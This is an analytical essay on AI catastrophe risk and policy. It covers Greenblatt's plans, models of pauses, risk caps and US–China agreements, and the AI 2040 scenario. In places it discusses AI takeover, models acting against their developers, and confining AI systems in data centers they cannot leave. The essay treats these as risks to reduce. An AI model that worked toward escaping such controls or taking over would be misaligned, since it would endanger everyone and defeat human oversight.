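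The baseline that these plans imply must lie between 7 and 75 percent. On the podcast, Greenblatt put the probability of a takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". He said this about a year after publishing the plans, and the two sets of figures may not cover the same period. If they do, and the baseline is 35 percent, Plan A could be up to 59 percent likely, assuming every other plan is as dangerous as Plan E. Plan E could be up to 41 percent likely, assuming every other plan is as safe as Plan A. Knowing his baseline and the risks under his best and worst plans therefore reveals very little about which plan he expects.

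### The safest plan and the plan most worth working on

Greenblatt estimates that Plan A is the safest of the five, but he concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. Someone who could choose a plan for the whole world should choose A, unless its drawbacks are too great. Everyone else has to consider how likely each plan is and how much difference their work would make under it.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two ways that work can lower the risk. It defines a developer's safety budget as the amount of usefulness the developer gives up for safety. A developer with a small budget can add a few safeguards, while one with a large budget might refuse to train or release a model whose risks it couldn't reduce. Some work enlarges the budget, for example by persuading a company to use its lead for safety or governments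 to sign a treaty. Other work gets more safety from a given budget.

Here is an example of the second kind, with invented numbers for everything except the 7 percent takeover risk under Plan A. Suppose Plan A is 10 percent likely, and Plan D is 50 percent likely with a takeover risk of 40 percent. Research designed for Plan D that removed a tenth of the risk there would lower the baseline by 0.50 × 4, or 2 percentage points. The same success under Plan A would lower it by 0.10 × 0.7, or 0.07 points. Even research that made Plan A perfectly safe would lower the baseline by only 0.7 points, because Plan A is unlikely and its risk is already much lower than Plan D's.

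Greenblatt made this argument in an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. He thinks the safety community has concentrated too much on optimistic worlds, and defends work on desperate ones "because that's where a lot of the risk lives". But high risk alone doesn't make a plan worth preparing for. Plan E is the most dangerous of the five, and research for it would be nearly useless if nobody at the company were willing to apply the results. This is why, under Plan E, he proposes working to increase political will.

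The first kind of work makes a better plan more likely. With the same numbers, a campaign that moved 1 percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the baseline by 0.01 × (40 − 7), or 0.33 points. It would have to move about 6 points to match the research program for Plan D. Moving 1 point from Plan E to Plan D would lower the baseline by 0.01 × (75 − 40), or 0.35 points. That move might only require a few concerned people to take jobs at a company that has none, while the move from D to A requires an international agreement. Greenblatt's emphasis on the staff and leaders of AI companies makes sense if moves like the one from E to D are much easier.

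The case for Plan D depends on whether a small team can achieve anything. In *Ten people on the inside*, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes ten people who are very worried about misalignment and work at an AI company that only pays lip service to AI risk. They might have 3 percent of the company's computing power. They can introduce only measures that take few resources and don't get in anyone's way, since the company must find it easier to put up with the team than to fire them. Shlegeris thinks ten very thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

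Several readers thought Greenblatt was too optimistic. One believed that almost anything useful the team did would disrupt other people's work. He guessed that the team would get 0.3 percent of the computing power, but thought it could do useful safety work even with that. Another suggested that the company might keep the team from finding out what other departments were doing, or learn to stop hiring such people. Some of the disagreement is about who the ten are. One reader doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, but thought ten well-chosen ones might.

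This disagreement could reverse the conclusion of the invented example. If the research removed only a hundredth of the risk under Plan D instead of a tenth, it would lower the baseline by 0.2 percentage points, less than a campaign that made Plan A 1 percentage point more likely and Plan D 1 percentage point less likely.

Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to do research that the ten people inside can use. He suggests that if one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize this research over reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, the people inside a careless company should focus on stopping it from causing a catastrophe, because others can do the research.

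One reader of Shlegeris's essay warned against planning only for the most likely future, because some plans for making AI safe are far more useful than others, and the best one to work on might help only in a minority of futures. The arithmetic supports this. A program that removed 30 percentage points of risk under a plan with a 10 percent chance would lower the baseline by 3 points, more than the program for Plan D. But it couldn't be a program for Plan A, where there are only 7 points to remove. The example also ignores an advantage of safety measures that need little time and few people. A developer with ten years could still use measures designed for ten people in a hurry, but a team with a few weeks couldn't use a ten-year research program.

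Treating political will as something no one can influence is risky. If everyone who prefers Plan A works on Plan D because Plan A is unlikely, Plan A may become even less likely. In 2023, Greenblatt wrote that he would settle for safety standards because international coordination was lacking. Daniel Filan replied that whoever ran the United States would be in a great position to seek that coordination. Greenblatt thought it would probably still be hard to get enough of it, and Filan answered that nobody will get it without at least trying to communicate what they think would be better.

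Greenblatt hasn't given up on the safest option. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists him as a co-author of AI 2040, a scenario of how the world might develop superintelligence slowly. Its proposals are also called Plan A, and Lawfare reports that his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt them. Such a change can alter which plan is most worth working on, even if the risk under every plan stays the same.

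### What a policy causes and what it reveals

Greenblatt said in a note on his 2023 list that his estimates include evidential updates, meaning changes in belief that come from learning that a policy has been adopted. If the world managed to coordinate a strong pause, he wrote, "probably other good stuff is happening" as well. His 3 percent is therefore the risk in the kind of world that would adopt such a pause, and the pause itself may not account for the full 32-point drop from his baseline.

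An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the world's governments are competent at dealing with AI. Their chance of signing a treaty to pause is 50 percent if they are competent and 5 percent if they are not. The treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in either case, from 15 to 10 percent if governments are competent and from 45 to 40 percent if they are not.

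Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit this description.

| Governments | Worlds with a treaty | Catastrophes among them | Worlds without a treaty | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 150 | 15 | 150 | about 23 |
| Not competent | 35 | 14 | 665 | about 299 |
| All | 185 | 29 (16%) | 815 | about 322 (39%) |

In this example, catastrophe happens in about 16 percent of the worlds with a treaty and 39 percent of those without one. The treaty accounts for only 5 points of the nearly 24-point gap. The other 19 arise because competent governments, which handle AI better whether or not they sign a treaty, run 81 percent of the worlds with one and only 18 percent of the worlds without one. The baseline happens to be 35 percent, the same as Greenblatt's in 2023.

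If somebody imposed the treaty on all 1,000 worlds, the risk would be 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 40, or 31 percent. If somebody prevented it everywhere, the risk would be 0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × 45, or 36 percent, so the treaty itself lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Statisticians write the 31 percent as P(catastrophe | do(treaty)), where "do" means that someone brings the treaty about from outside, whatever the governments are like. The ordinary conditional probability, P(catastrophe | treaty), is 16 percent. That figure is correct for the worlds in which treaties happen, but it would badly mislead a government that wanted to know what signing one would achieve.

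People make the same mistake in medicine. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about making decisions with prediction markets, notes that people with plenty of vitamin D have lower death rates, partly because they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself may lower the risk of death only a little. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a political example, in which Hillary Clinton's election as president is correlated with a nuclear attack on the United States because both depend on whether Kim Jong-un is still in power in North Korea, not because the election causes the attack. In the same way, the treaty and the lower risk both depend on competent governments. No one can run a randomized trial of treaties, so an estimate of what a treaty would do has to come from an argument about how it would work. Conditional probabilities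 from panels and prediction markets have the same problem.

Confusing the two numbers can make a policy look far more valuable than it is. With 39 and 16 percent, the rule for weighing trade-offs would justify a government giving up more than a quarter of the future's value for the treaty. With 36 and 31 percent, the limit is about 7 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.69). A campaigner who confused the numbers would also overestimate the benefit of making a treaty more likely. Raising the probability of a treaty by 1 percentage point, without making governments any more competent, lowers the baseline by 0.05 percentage points, not 0.24.

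The effect of a treaty would probably vary, because competent governments might enforce it well while reluctant ones might sign it and then ignore it. If it removed 10 points of risk in the first case and 1 in the second, imposing it everywhere would remove 3.7 points on average. But a campaign that only made a difference where governments were reluctant would remove 1 point in each world it changed. The campaigner needs to know the effect of the treaties that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

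A plan's adoption can also be a sign that AI is dangerous. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that society might insist on solving alignment after an AI had killed a thousand people. If governments pause mainly when AI has frightened them, pauses will happen mostly in dangerous worlds. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. In a dangerous world, a pause has a 40 percent chance of happening and cuts the risk from 50 to 40 percent. In a fairly safe world, it has a 5 percent chance of happening and cuts the risk from 5 to 4 percent. The risk is then about 36 percent in worlds with a pause and 22 percent in worlds without one. Someone who compared only those two numbers would conclude that pausing was dangerous, even though it reduces the risk in both kinds of world.

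Greenblatt's conditional risks could overstate or understate what a policy would achieve, depending on which of these influences is stronger. He evidently thought in 2023 that strong coordination would be good news. The agency's 5 percent probably reflects some good news too, since he wrote that the figure depended heavily on the details and on political support.

The five plans of 2025 differ somewhat from the treaty example because Greenblatt defines them partly by political will. In the treaty example, competence distorts the comparison because the treaty doesn't create it. But if someone could make governments competent, the risk without a treaty would fall from 45 to 15 percent, six times the reduction from the treaty itself. Similarly, people who created the political will for Plan A might cause much of the difference between 75 and 7 percent. How much would depend on why the will had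 been missing. If companies had been careless only because nobody pressed them, more pressure could bring most of the benefit. If the will was missing because two countries were close to war, getting them to sign an agreement might leave most of the danger in place.

Estimates of what work can achieve within one plan are easier to interpret. The ten people at an indifferent company have to estimate how much their presence lowers the risk, and the company is equally indifferent with or without them. They could be wrong, but they don't have to work out how much of the difference in risk comes from a better-governed world.

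## A model in which the same 75 percent risk supports opposite policies

Greenblatt assigned a risk to each plan by judgment, so his figures can't show how a change in one assumption would reorder the plans. The economist Li Gan has built a model that can. It starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published AI 2040. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes four rules that the US government could impose on AI companies:

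- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. Only the remainder can go to making models more capable.
- A lag on the models that help with AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, for example.
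- A cap on risk. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the danger it creates, and the government would set a limit.

The group would begin with the pause, because it is simple, then add either the minimum shares or the lag, and work towards the cap. It thinks the cap is the best rule if the assessors are good. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

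In the worked example of a cap, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under the cap, with the United States still ahead of China. With three leading companies, the cap allows each roughly 1 percent risk a month. The group calls this limit "enormously high" and offers the figures only "for the sake of example".

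The 75 percent is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. For anyone who feels sure that they will, it is also the baseline.

### Two kinds of hazard

Gan models the 18 months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. This paper and his two companion papers are preprints dated November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts. He says that he checked all of Claude's output and that the numbers in the paper are judgments, not estimates. Gan's model can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but its percentages are only as reliable as the invented example they come from.

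Catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard is the rate per month at which it strikes, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of keeping a model running for a month, and it depends on the model's capability. A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and it gets more chances the longer it runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, so a company that takes twice as long to make the same advance faces the same total step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

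If H is the cumulative hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because e^(−1.386) is 0.25, and a 40 percent probability corresponds to 0.511.

The equation shows why going slowly isn't automatically safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a steady slowdown would leave the total step hazard the same and increase the total state hazard, because every dangerous model would be around for longer. A slowdown reduces total risk only if it produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the added state hazard.

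Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan infers it from the 40 percent risk. He treats that risk as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which total computing power stays constant and safety research keeps its usual share. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. To reach the total of 0.511 that corresponds to a 40 percent risk, the year's research must cut all later hazard to 35.6 percent of what it would have been (0.356 × 1.386 + 0.018). This means research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining later hazard each month, which is the model's standard safety productivity.

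This step is questionable, because the AI Futures Project gave 40 percent as the risk under a cap, not under a pause. When Gan simulates a cap at the standard productivity, the risk is 65 percent.

### When a month's pause helps

Suppose developers pause for one month. Safety research continues, and afterwards they carry on exactly as they would have done. Let w be the monthly hazard of the models that exist during the pause, A the cumulative hazard still to come, and m the safety knowledge that a month of research adds. The pause costs about w in extra hazard. It also removes about a fraction m of all the hazard to come, which saves m × A. A pause therefore lowers the risk if

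m × A > w, or m > w ÷ A

At the standard productivity, m is 0.086. The table applies the condition to pauses that start at different points in the 18 months, using the paper's formulas and parameters.

| Pause starts in month | Hazard still to come (A) | Monthly hazard of waiting (w) | Smallest m that makes a pause worthwhile | Share of standard productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2% |
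| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 17% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 57% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 0.277 | 321% |

Farah and Gus, two more invented people, both put the risk at full speed at 75 percent. Farah accepts the standard productivity for safety research, and Gus thinks it is half that. At the start, both favor a pause, since one would be justified even if safety research had a fiftieth of the standard productivity. In month 15, Farah still favors a pause, but Gus, whose m is 0.043, thinks it would raise the risk. By month 17, both oppose a pause. Their disagreement in month 15 comes entirely from safety productivity, which can't be inferred from a p(doom) of 75 percent.

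The minimum rises so steeply because progress in the model speeds up further progress, and three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three months.

### A pause when safety research achieves nothing

Under this condition, a pause never helps if m is zero. But the condition assumes that developers continue at the same speed after the pause, even though computing power keeps growing while they wait. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so developers who resume after a year have four times as much. They then spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels.

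Gan calculates the effect of a 12-month pause when safety research is worthless and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk.

| Pause starts in month | Change in risk (percentage points) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.7 | 70.3% |
| 1.5 | −4.9 | 70.1% |
| 10 | −3.6 | 71.4% |
| 12.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 15 | +7.7 | 82.7% |

A pause at the start increases the cumulative hazard by 0.028 while developers wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. Someone who expects nothing from safety research could therefore still favor an early pause. In a slower scenario with a 36-month full-speed period, the benefit of pausing at the start shrinks to 2.3 points, and pauses help until month 30.

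This benefit comes from the rapid catch-up that critics of pauses worry about when they discuss overhang. In the model, catching up quickly is an advantage because the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast developers take it. If rushing makes a step more dangerous, for example by leaving no time to test a new AI system, catching up quickly could add risk. People who disagree about overhang may therefore disagree specifically about the step hazard.

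Rules that slow development without stopping it do worse when safety research is worthless. The minimum shares of computing power raise the risk by 5.4 points, and the lag on models used for research raises it by 16.8. Both prolong the time spent at dangerous levels, while an early pause adds months when the models are still fairly safe.

### The same risk under different rules

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's rules at several levels of safety productivity. He adjusts each rule to delay progress by at most 12 months, roughly the lead that the United States can give up, and rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. In the version of the pause shown here, developers shift the computing power they stop using to make models more capable to safety research.

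| Safety productivity | Pause with safety research | Minimum shares | Lag on research models | Cap on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of standard | 54% | 60% | 87% | over 99% |
| Half of standard | 40% | 40% | 81% | 96% |
| Standard | 20% | 16% | 68% | 65% |
| 1.5 times standard | 10% | 7% | 55% | 15% |
| Standard at first, tripling as models improve | 20% | 12% | 56% | 10% |

Gus, who thinks productivity is half the standard value, should oppose the cap because, on his view, it raises the risk from 75 to 96 percent. Someone who thinks productivity is 1.5 times the standard value should support the cap because, on their view, it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If the only options were full speed and the cap, these two people would give the same p(doom) and want opposite policies.

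The cap's effect depends so heavily on research productivity because the cap does nothing until the hazard reaches the limit, so the delay comes when the models are most dangerous. The delay lowers the risk if research during those months achieves a lot, but otherwise raises it. The pause and the minimum shares produce knowledge earlier and lower the risk at every productivity in the table.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late. It argues that fixed shares of computing power gain most of their time at low capability levels, and that time is more valuable with smarter AI systems because they can help with safety research. Gan's standard case assumes that a month of research is equally productive at every level. In the last row of the table, research is more productive at higher levels, and the cap becomes the safest of the four rules, just ahead of the minimum shares. So someone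 could reasonably prefer the cap because they expect AI systems to become good safety researchers, while being just as worried as someone who prefers the minimum shares.

The group's estimate of 40 percent risk under a cap also fits a higher productivity than Gan's. In the table, raising productivity from the standard to 1.5 times the standard lowers the risk under a cap from 65 to 15 percent, so a productivity between the two would give 40 percent.

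### Learning first

The safest policies in the paper do as much safety research as possible at the beginning. In the main version, developers spend 12 months using all their computing power for safety research, then follow the full-speed schedule one year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of it, rather than the half it would have needed without the delay. The other seven eighths can go to safety.

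Gan designed this policy around two promises a regulator might make, that the hazard will never exceed 0.049 a month across the industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard 57 times the limit. At the standard productivity, even developers who did only safety research would need 17.2 months to reduce it to the limit. Development can last at most 30 months, so a regulator can't keep both promises under any policy if productivity is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or 57 percent of the standard. Under Learning first, the regulator can keep both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the standard. The paper doesn't establish whether any policy would make this possible between 57 and 69 percent.

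At 69 percent of the standard productivity, learning first leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. The abstract compares this with a 75 percent risk at full speed, but that figure assumes the standard productivity, where learning first leaves only a 2 percent risk. Lower productivity makes full speed more dangerous too, because Gan keeps the hazards fixed in this part of the paper. The risk at full speed would be 93.5 percent at half the standard productivity, so at 69 percent of the standard it would be somewhere between 75 and 93.5 percent.

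A version in which customers lose less also leaves a risk of 8 percent, and this time the comparison with 75 percent is fair. Developers spend 7.5 months doing only safety research. Then, while they catch up with the delayed schedule, they devote 21 percent of their computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years, compared with 13 percent under the main version, in which they get nothing for 30 months. In the slower, 36-month scenario, the main version would leave a risk of 0.5 percent at the standard productivity, but customers would lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

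Reducing the risk from 75 to 8 percent would justify giving up as much as 73 percent of the value of the future (0.67 ÷ 0.92), under the rule for weighing what a policy gives up. Learning first gives up far less, only a few percent of five years' services. Anyone who accepts the model but still opposes learning first would need to point to a harm it leaves out, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

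They could also doubt that early research would protect later models. In Gan's standard case, what developers learn from the first models works just as well on the last ones, and a 12-month safety pause at the start leaves a risk of about 15 percent. If half of this knowledge becomes useless along the way, the same pause leaves a risk of about 31 percent. If research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause moves to month 9.2, because stronger models are better subjects for research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence also includes this possibility.

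Two researchers could thus agree about everything else and still disagree about when to pause, if one thinks today's alignment methods will carry over to superintelligence and the other thinks they will break down. Researchers can partly test whether methods carry over by checking whether one developed on one model still works on the next. But the most important transfer, to systems smarter than any person, is the hardest to test in advance.

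### A rival country

So far, the model has a single frontier, and other countries appear only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and develops at full speed unless it agrees to stop. At first, 81 percent of this follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The AI Futures Project likewise estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

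| Policy | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

A race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, rather than 75 percent, because either country's AI can now cause one. Safety research continues during all the pauses, but the follower's research is half as productive as the leader's full-speed program.

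The gap between 29 and 27 percent is small partly because the follower's systems stay below the level the model counts as dangerous throughout the leader's 12-month pause, so stopping the follower then prevents very little risk. An agreement matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. A leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead, but two countries that both stop can continue for years, and the second year lowers the risk by another 20 percentage points.

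A government that believed these figures would want an agreement, but it should also be willing to pause alone if it couldn't get one. That conflicts with the common argument that pausing is pointless or dangerous unless China does the same. Someone who makes that argument could accept the 80 percent risk from a race but believe that the follower would catch up in three months or be far more careless than the model assumes.

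For every figure in the table, Gan assumes that when the first country finishes, its AI also ends the danger from the other country's systems, perhaps through some defensive action. If those systems remain dangerous until the other country finishes too, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. This assumption therefore affects the estimated risk of a two-year pause far more than most disagreements about AI safety would, and the paper offers no evidence for or against it.

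### Rules that protect one country and endanger the world

Some domestic rules reduce the risk from the leader's own systems but increase the overall risk once a racing follower is included. When the leader is considered alone, a cap on risk lowers its risk from 75 to 65 percent, and a lag on the models used for research lowers it to 68 percent. If the follower is racing, the cap raises the world's risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

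Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when its systems are already very capable. The follower then catches up and runs equally capable systems with less safety knowledge, so two dangerous programs operate at the same time for a long while. Assessors who looked only at American companies would report that the cap was working.

Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. With 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the global risk is 41 percent, which is much lower than with racing but higher than the 29 percent from a 12-month pause by the leader. If the leader keeps safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5 percent. The global risk is then 57 percent, with 24 points from the leader's systems and 33 from the follower's.

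Without a foreign rival, a rule chosen to benefit the domestic companies would allow only 0.06 percent for capability research and reduce their risk to 6 percent. With a foreign rival that starts behind, the same rule would let the rival overtake them after about 13.6 months. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about very strict domestic limits if one expects other countries to follow America's example and the other expects them to race ahead.

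### Whether a mutual pause would last

The low figures for two- and three-year pauses depend on both countries keeping their word. Each would be tempted to develop AI secretly while the other waited. Gan examines this with a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 unless the other finds out in time, in which case the other restarts its own program and each gets 1.0.

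If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. That equals 2.5, the value of honesty, when p is about 0.32. Inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time to make honesty the better choice, although a country that cheated anyway would still avoid being caught in time about two times in three.

"In time" means before the follower's secret program reaches the leader's frozen frontier. The gap between the countries' visible systems stays the same during the pause, but a secret program that starts later catches up faster because the follower has more computing power by then. It takes 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. As the time to respond shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive to keep the same chance of catching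 cheating in time, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In Gan's example, the cost of inspections reaches that limit in month 18.9.

The pause can last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but can't begin if they cost twice as much. At the standard cost, requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends the pause to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. All of these pauses are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI 2040 scenario. The length of the full-speed period hardly changes the dates, but the countries' relative strength matters. If the follower starts six months behind with as much computing power as the leader, it initially needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the standard cost of inspections.

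These dates are even less reliable than the risk figures. Gan says he has no evidence to guide some of the values he gives to survival and control, and the standard cost of inspections is another assumption. He also assumes that a temporary lead is a decisive advantage. But in his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the waiting leader, and the leader resumes after 36 months and still finishes first.

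The 2.3 percent figure understates the risk a government takes by signing a treaty, because it applies only if the 36-month pause holds, and the treaty might fail. If half of such treaties collapsed immediately into a race and the rest held, the risk of signing one would be about 41 percent (0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 80), higher than the 29 percent for pausing alone. A later collapse would be less dangerous, since both countries would have done more safety research by then. Two people who agree about the danger of a race can therefore disagree about a treaty because one trusts inspections more.

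### Rival companies

Companies in one country face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize. Each gains by finishing sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk. A common rule chosen to serve their joint interests would extend that to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

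All the labs would prefer the common rule, but a lab that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. A lab could argue for a law that slows everyone while continuing to develop quickly, without contradicting itself, although it would add to the danger in the meantime.

Regulating safety effort without regulating speed helps less. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it could lower the risk by improving safety work but wouldn't slow the race.

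### Starting from 25 percent

Gan repeats parts of the analysis with a risk of 25 percent at full speed. Making AI less dangerous at every level reduces A and w in the same proportion, so the smallest m that meets the condition for a useful pause, m × A > w, doesn't change. People who put the risk at 25 percent and 75 percent will therefore agree about whether a pause in month 15 would help if they agree about safety productivity and how the danger is spread over time, while Farah and Gus disagree even though both put the risk at 75 percent.

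The size of the benefit does depend on the starting level of risk. The 12-month pause that lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent would lower it from 25 to 10, a reduction of 15 points instead of 35. By the rule for weighing losses, the first reduction would justify giving up as much as 58 percent of the future's value, and the second about 17 percent. If a pause meant giving up a share between those limits, the person who starts at 75 percent would accept it and the person who starts at 25 percent would reject it. Both would accept a pause that gave up less.

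The lowest productivity at which a regulator can keep both promises also stays at 57 percent of the standard if the cap on hazard falls in proportion to the risk, from 0.049 to 0.010 a month. With the old cap, the regulator's promise would be much weaker.

Agreements between countries behave differently, because the danger of a race affects what each country is willing to do. The game described above assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, which is lower than in the simulations. When Gan uses the simulated 80 percent instead, the leader has no reason to restart its program after catching the follower cheating. Restarting would give it a 50 percent chance of gaining control, worth 4, but only a 20 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The average gain would be 0.4, while the extra development would reduce its payoff by 0.6. The follower knows this, so the threat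 to restart doesn't deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can work until month 10.4.

If full speed carries a 25 percent risk, a race between the countries carries a 28 percent risk, and the threat is credible from the first day. But avoiding the race is worth less in this case, so the countries won't pay as much for inspections. At the standard cost, the agreement can last only until month 0.1, and at half the cost, until month 5.3.

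## AI 2040 and the choice between a slowdown and a shutdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They offer it as a recommendation, not a forecast, and were still correcting it in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

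Many readers of AI 2040 also fear that a race to superintelligence will end in disaster, but some of them want a different policy. Some would shut AI development down for decades, and others would let research continue but make chips scarce.

### The plans

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI together. Scott Alexander, who worked on parts of the scenario, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Companies keep training stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then do alignment research inside data centers they can't leave. Development resumes in 2040, though Alexander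 says people should wait until 2100 if solving alignment takes that long.

In AI 2040, companies must publish their research methods, which gives them less reason to invest in better algorithms. The plan is for progress to come mostly from extra computing power, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country can bomb the other's without starting a world war. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal fails, destroying the data centers should return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

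The scenario also sketches alternatives, lettered much like Greenblatt's 2025 plans. Plan S is a worldwide shutdown. Plan A\* comes from a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement by a reader at Lightcone, an organization whose staff helped produce the scenario.

| Plan | Computing power | Algorithms | Intended delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grows under joint control | Governments and publication rules slow progress | About 10 years |
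| A\* | Governments restrict the supply of chips heavily | Progress continues, slowed by the shortage of chips | 15 to 30 years |
| S | Some supporters would destroy chips and factories | Development of stronger AI stops | More than 25 years |

### The authors' estimates for Plan A

In a late July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo cited roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He thought people would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions. If the risk from racing is 50 percent, the rule for weighing a policy's downsides would justify giving up as much as 41 percent of the future's value for Plan A (0.35 ÷ 0.85). He didn't give a figure for Plan S, but one of the authors told readers it was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

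Some of the 35-point difference may come from the kind of world that would adopt Plan A, as in the earlier example of competent governments. Alexander explains that in the story, America has unusual foresight and makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would.

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. They individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance, Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The range in the July interview is 5 to 20 percent, but that is for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo has changed his own estimate, but the introduction to Lawfare's interview doesn't specify whether he raised or lowered it.

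Friedman also reports AI 2040's estimate that the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If Kokotajlo's 15 percent already allows for that, the risk after a failure can't average more than about 31 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.48), well below the risk he sees in today's race. If the 15 percent applies only while the deal holds, and failure brings back a 50 percent risk, the total risk under Plan A is about 32 percent (0.52 × 15 + 0.48 × 50), which is still better than racing, but by a much smaller margin.

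### If the treaty breaks down

AI 2040 objects to Plan S mainly because a shutdown agreement would probably fail before it achieved anything. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A treaty with a 48 percent chance of failing in each decade would have a 27 percent chance of surviving twenty years and a 7 percent chance of surviving forty.

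The chance of failure may change over time. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the deal would be weakest at the start and become more stable as AI systems got better at enforcement and at detecting lies. This helps Plan A more than Plan S if building tools for enforcement and lie detection requires advanced AI. But AI would advance more slowly under Plan S, which might put less strain on the treaty.

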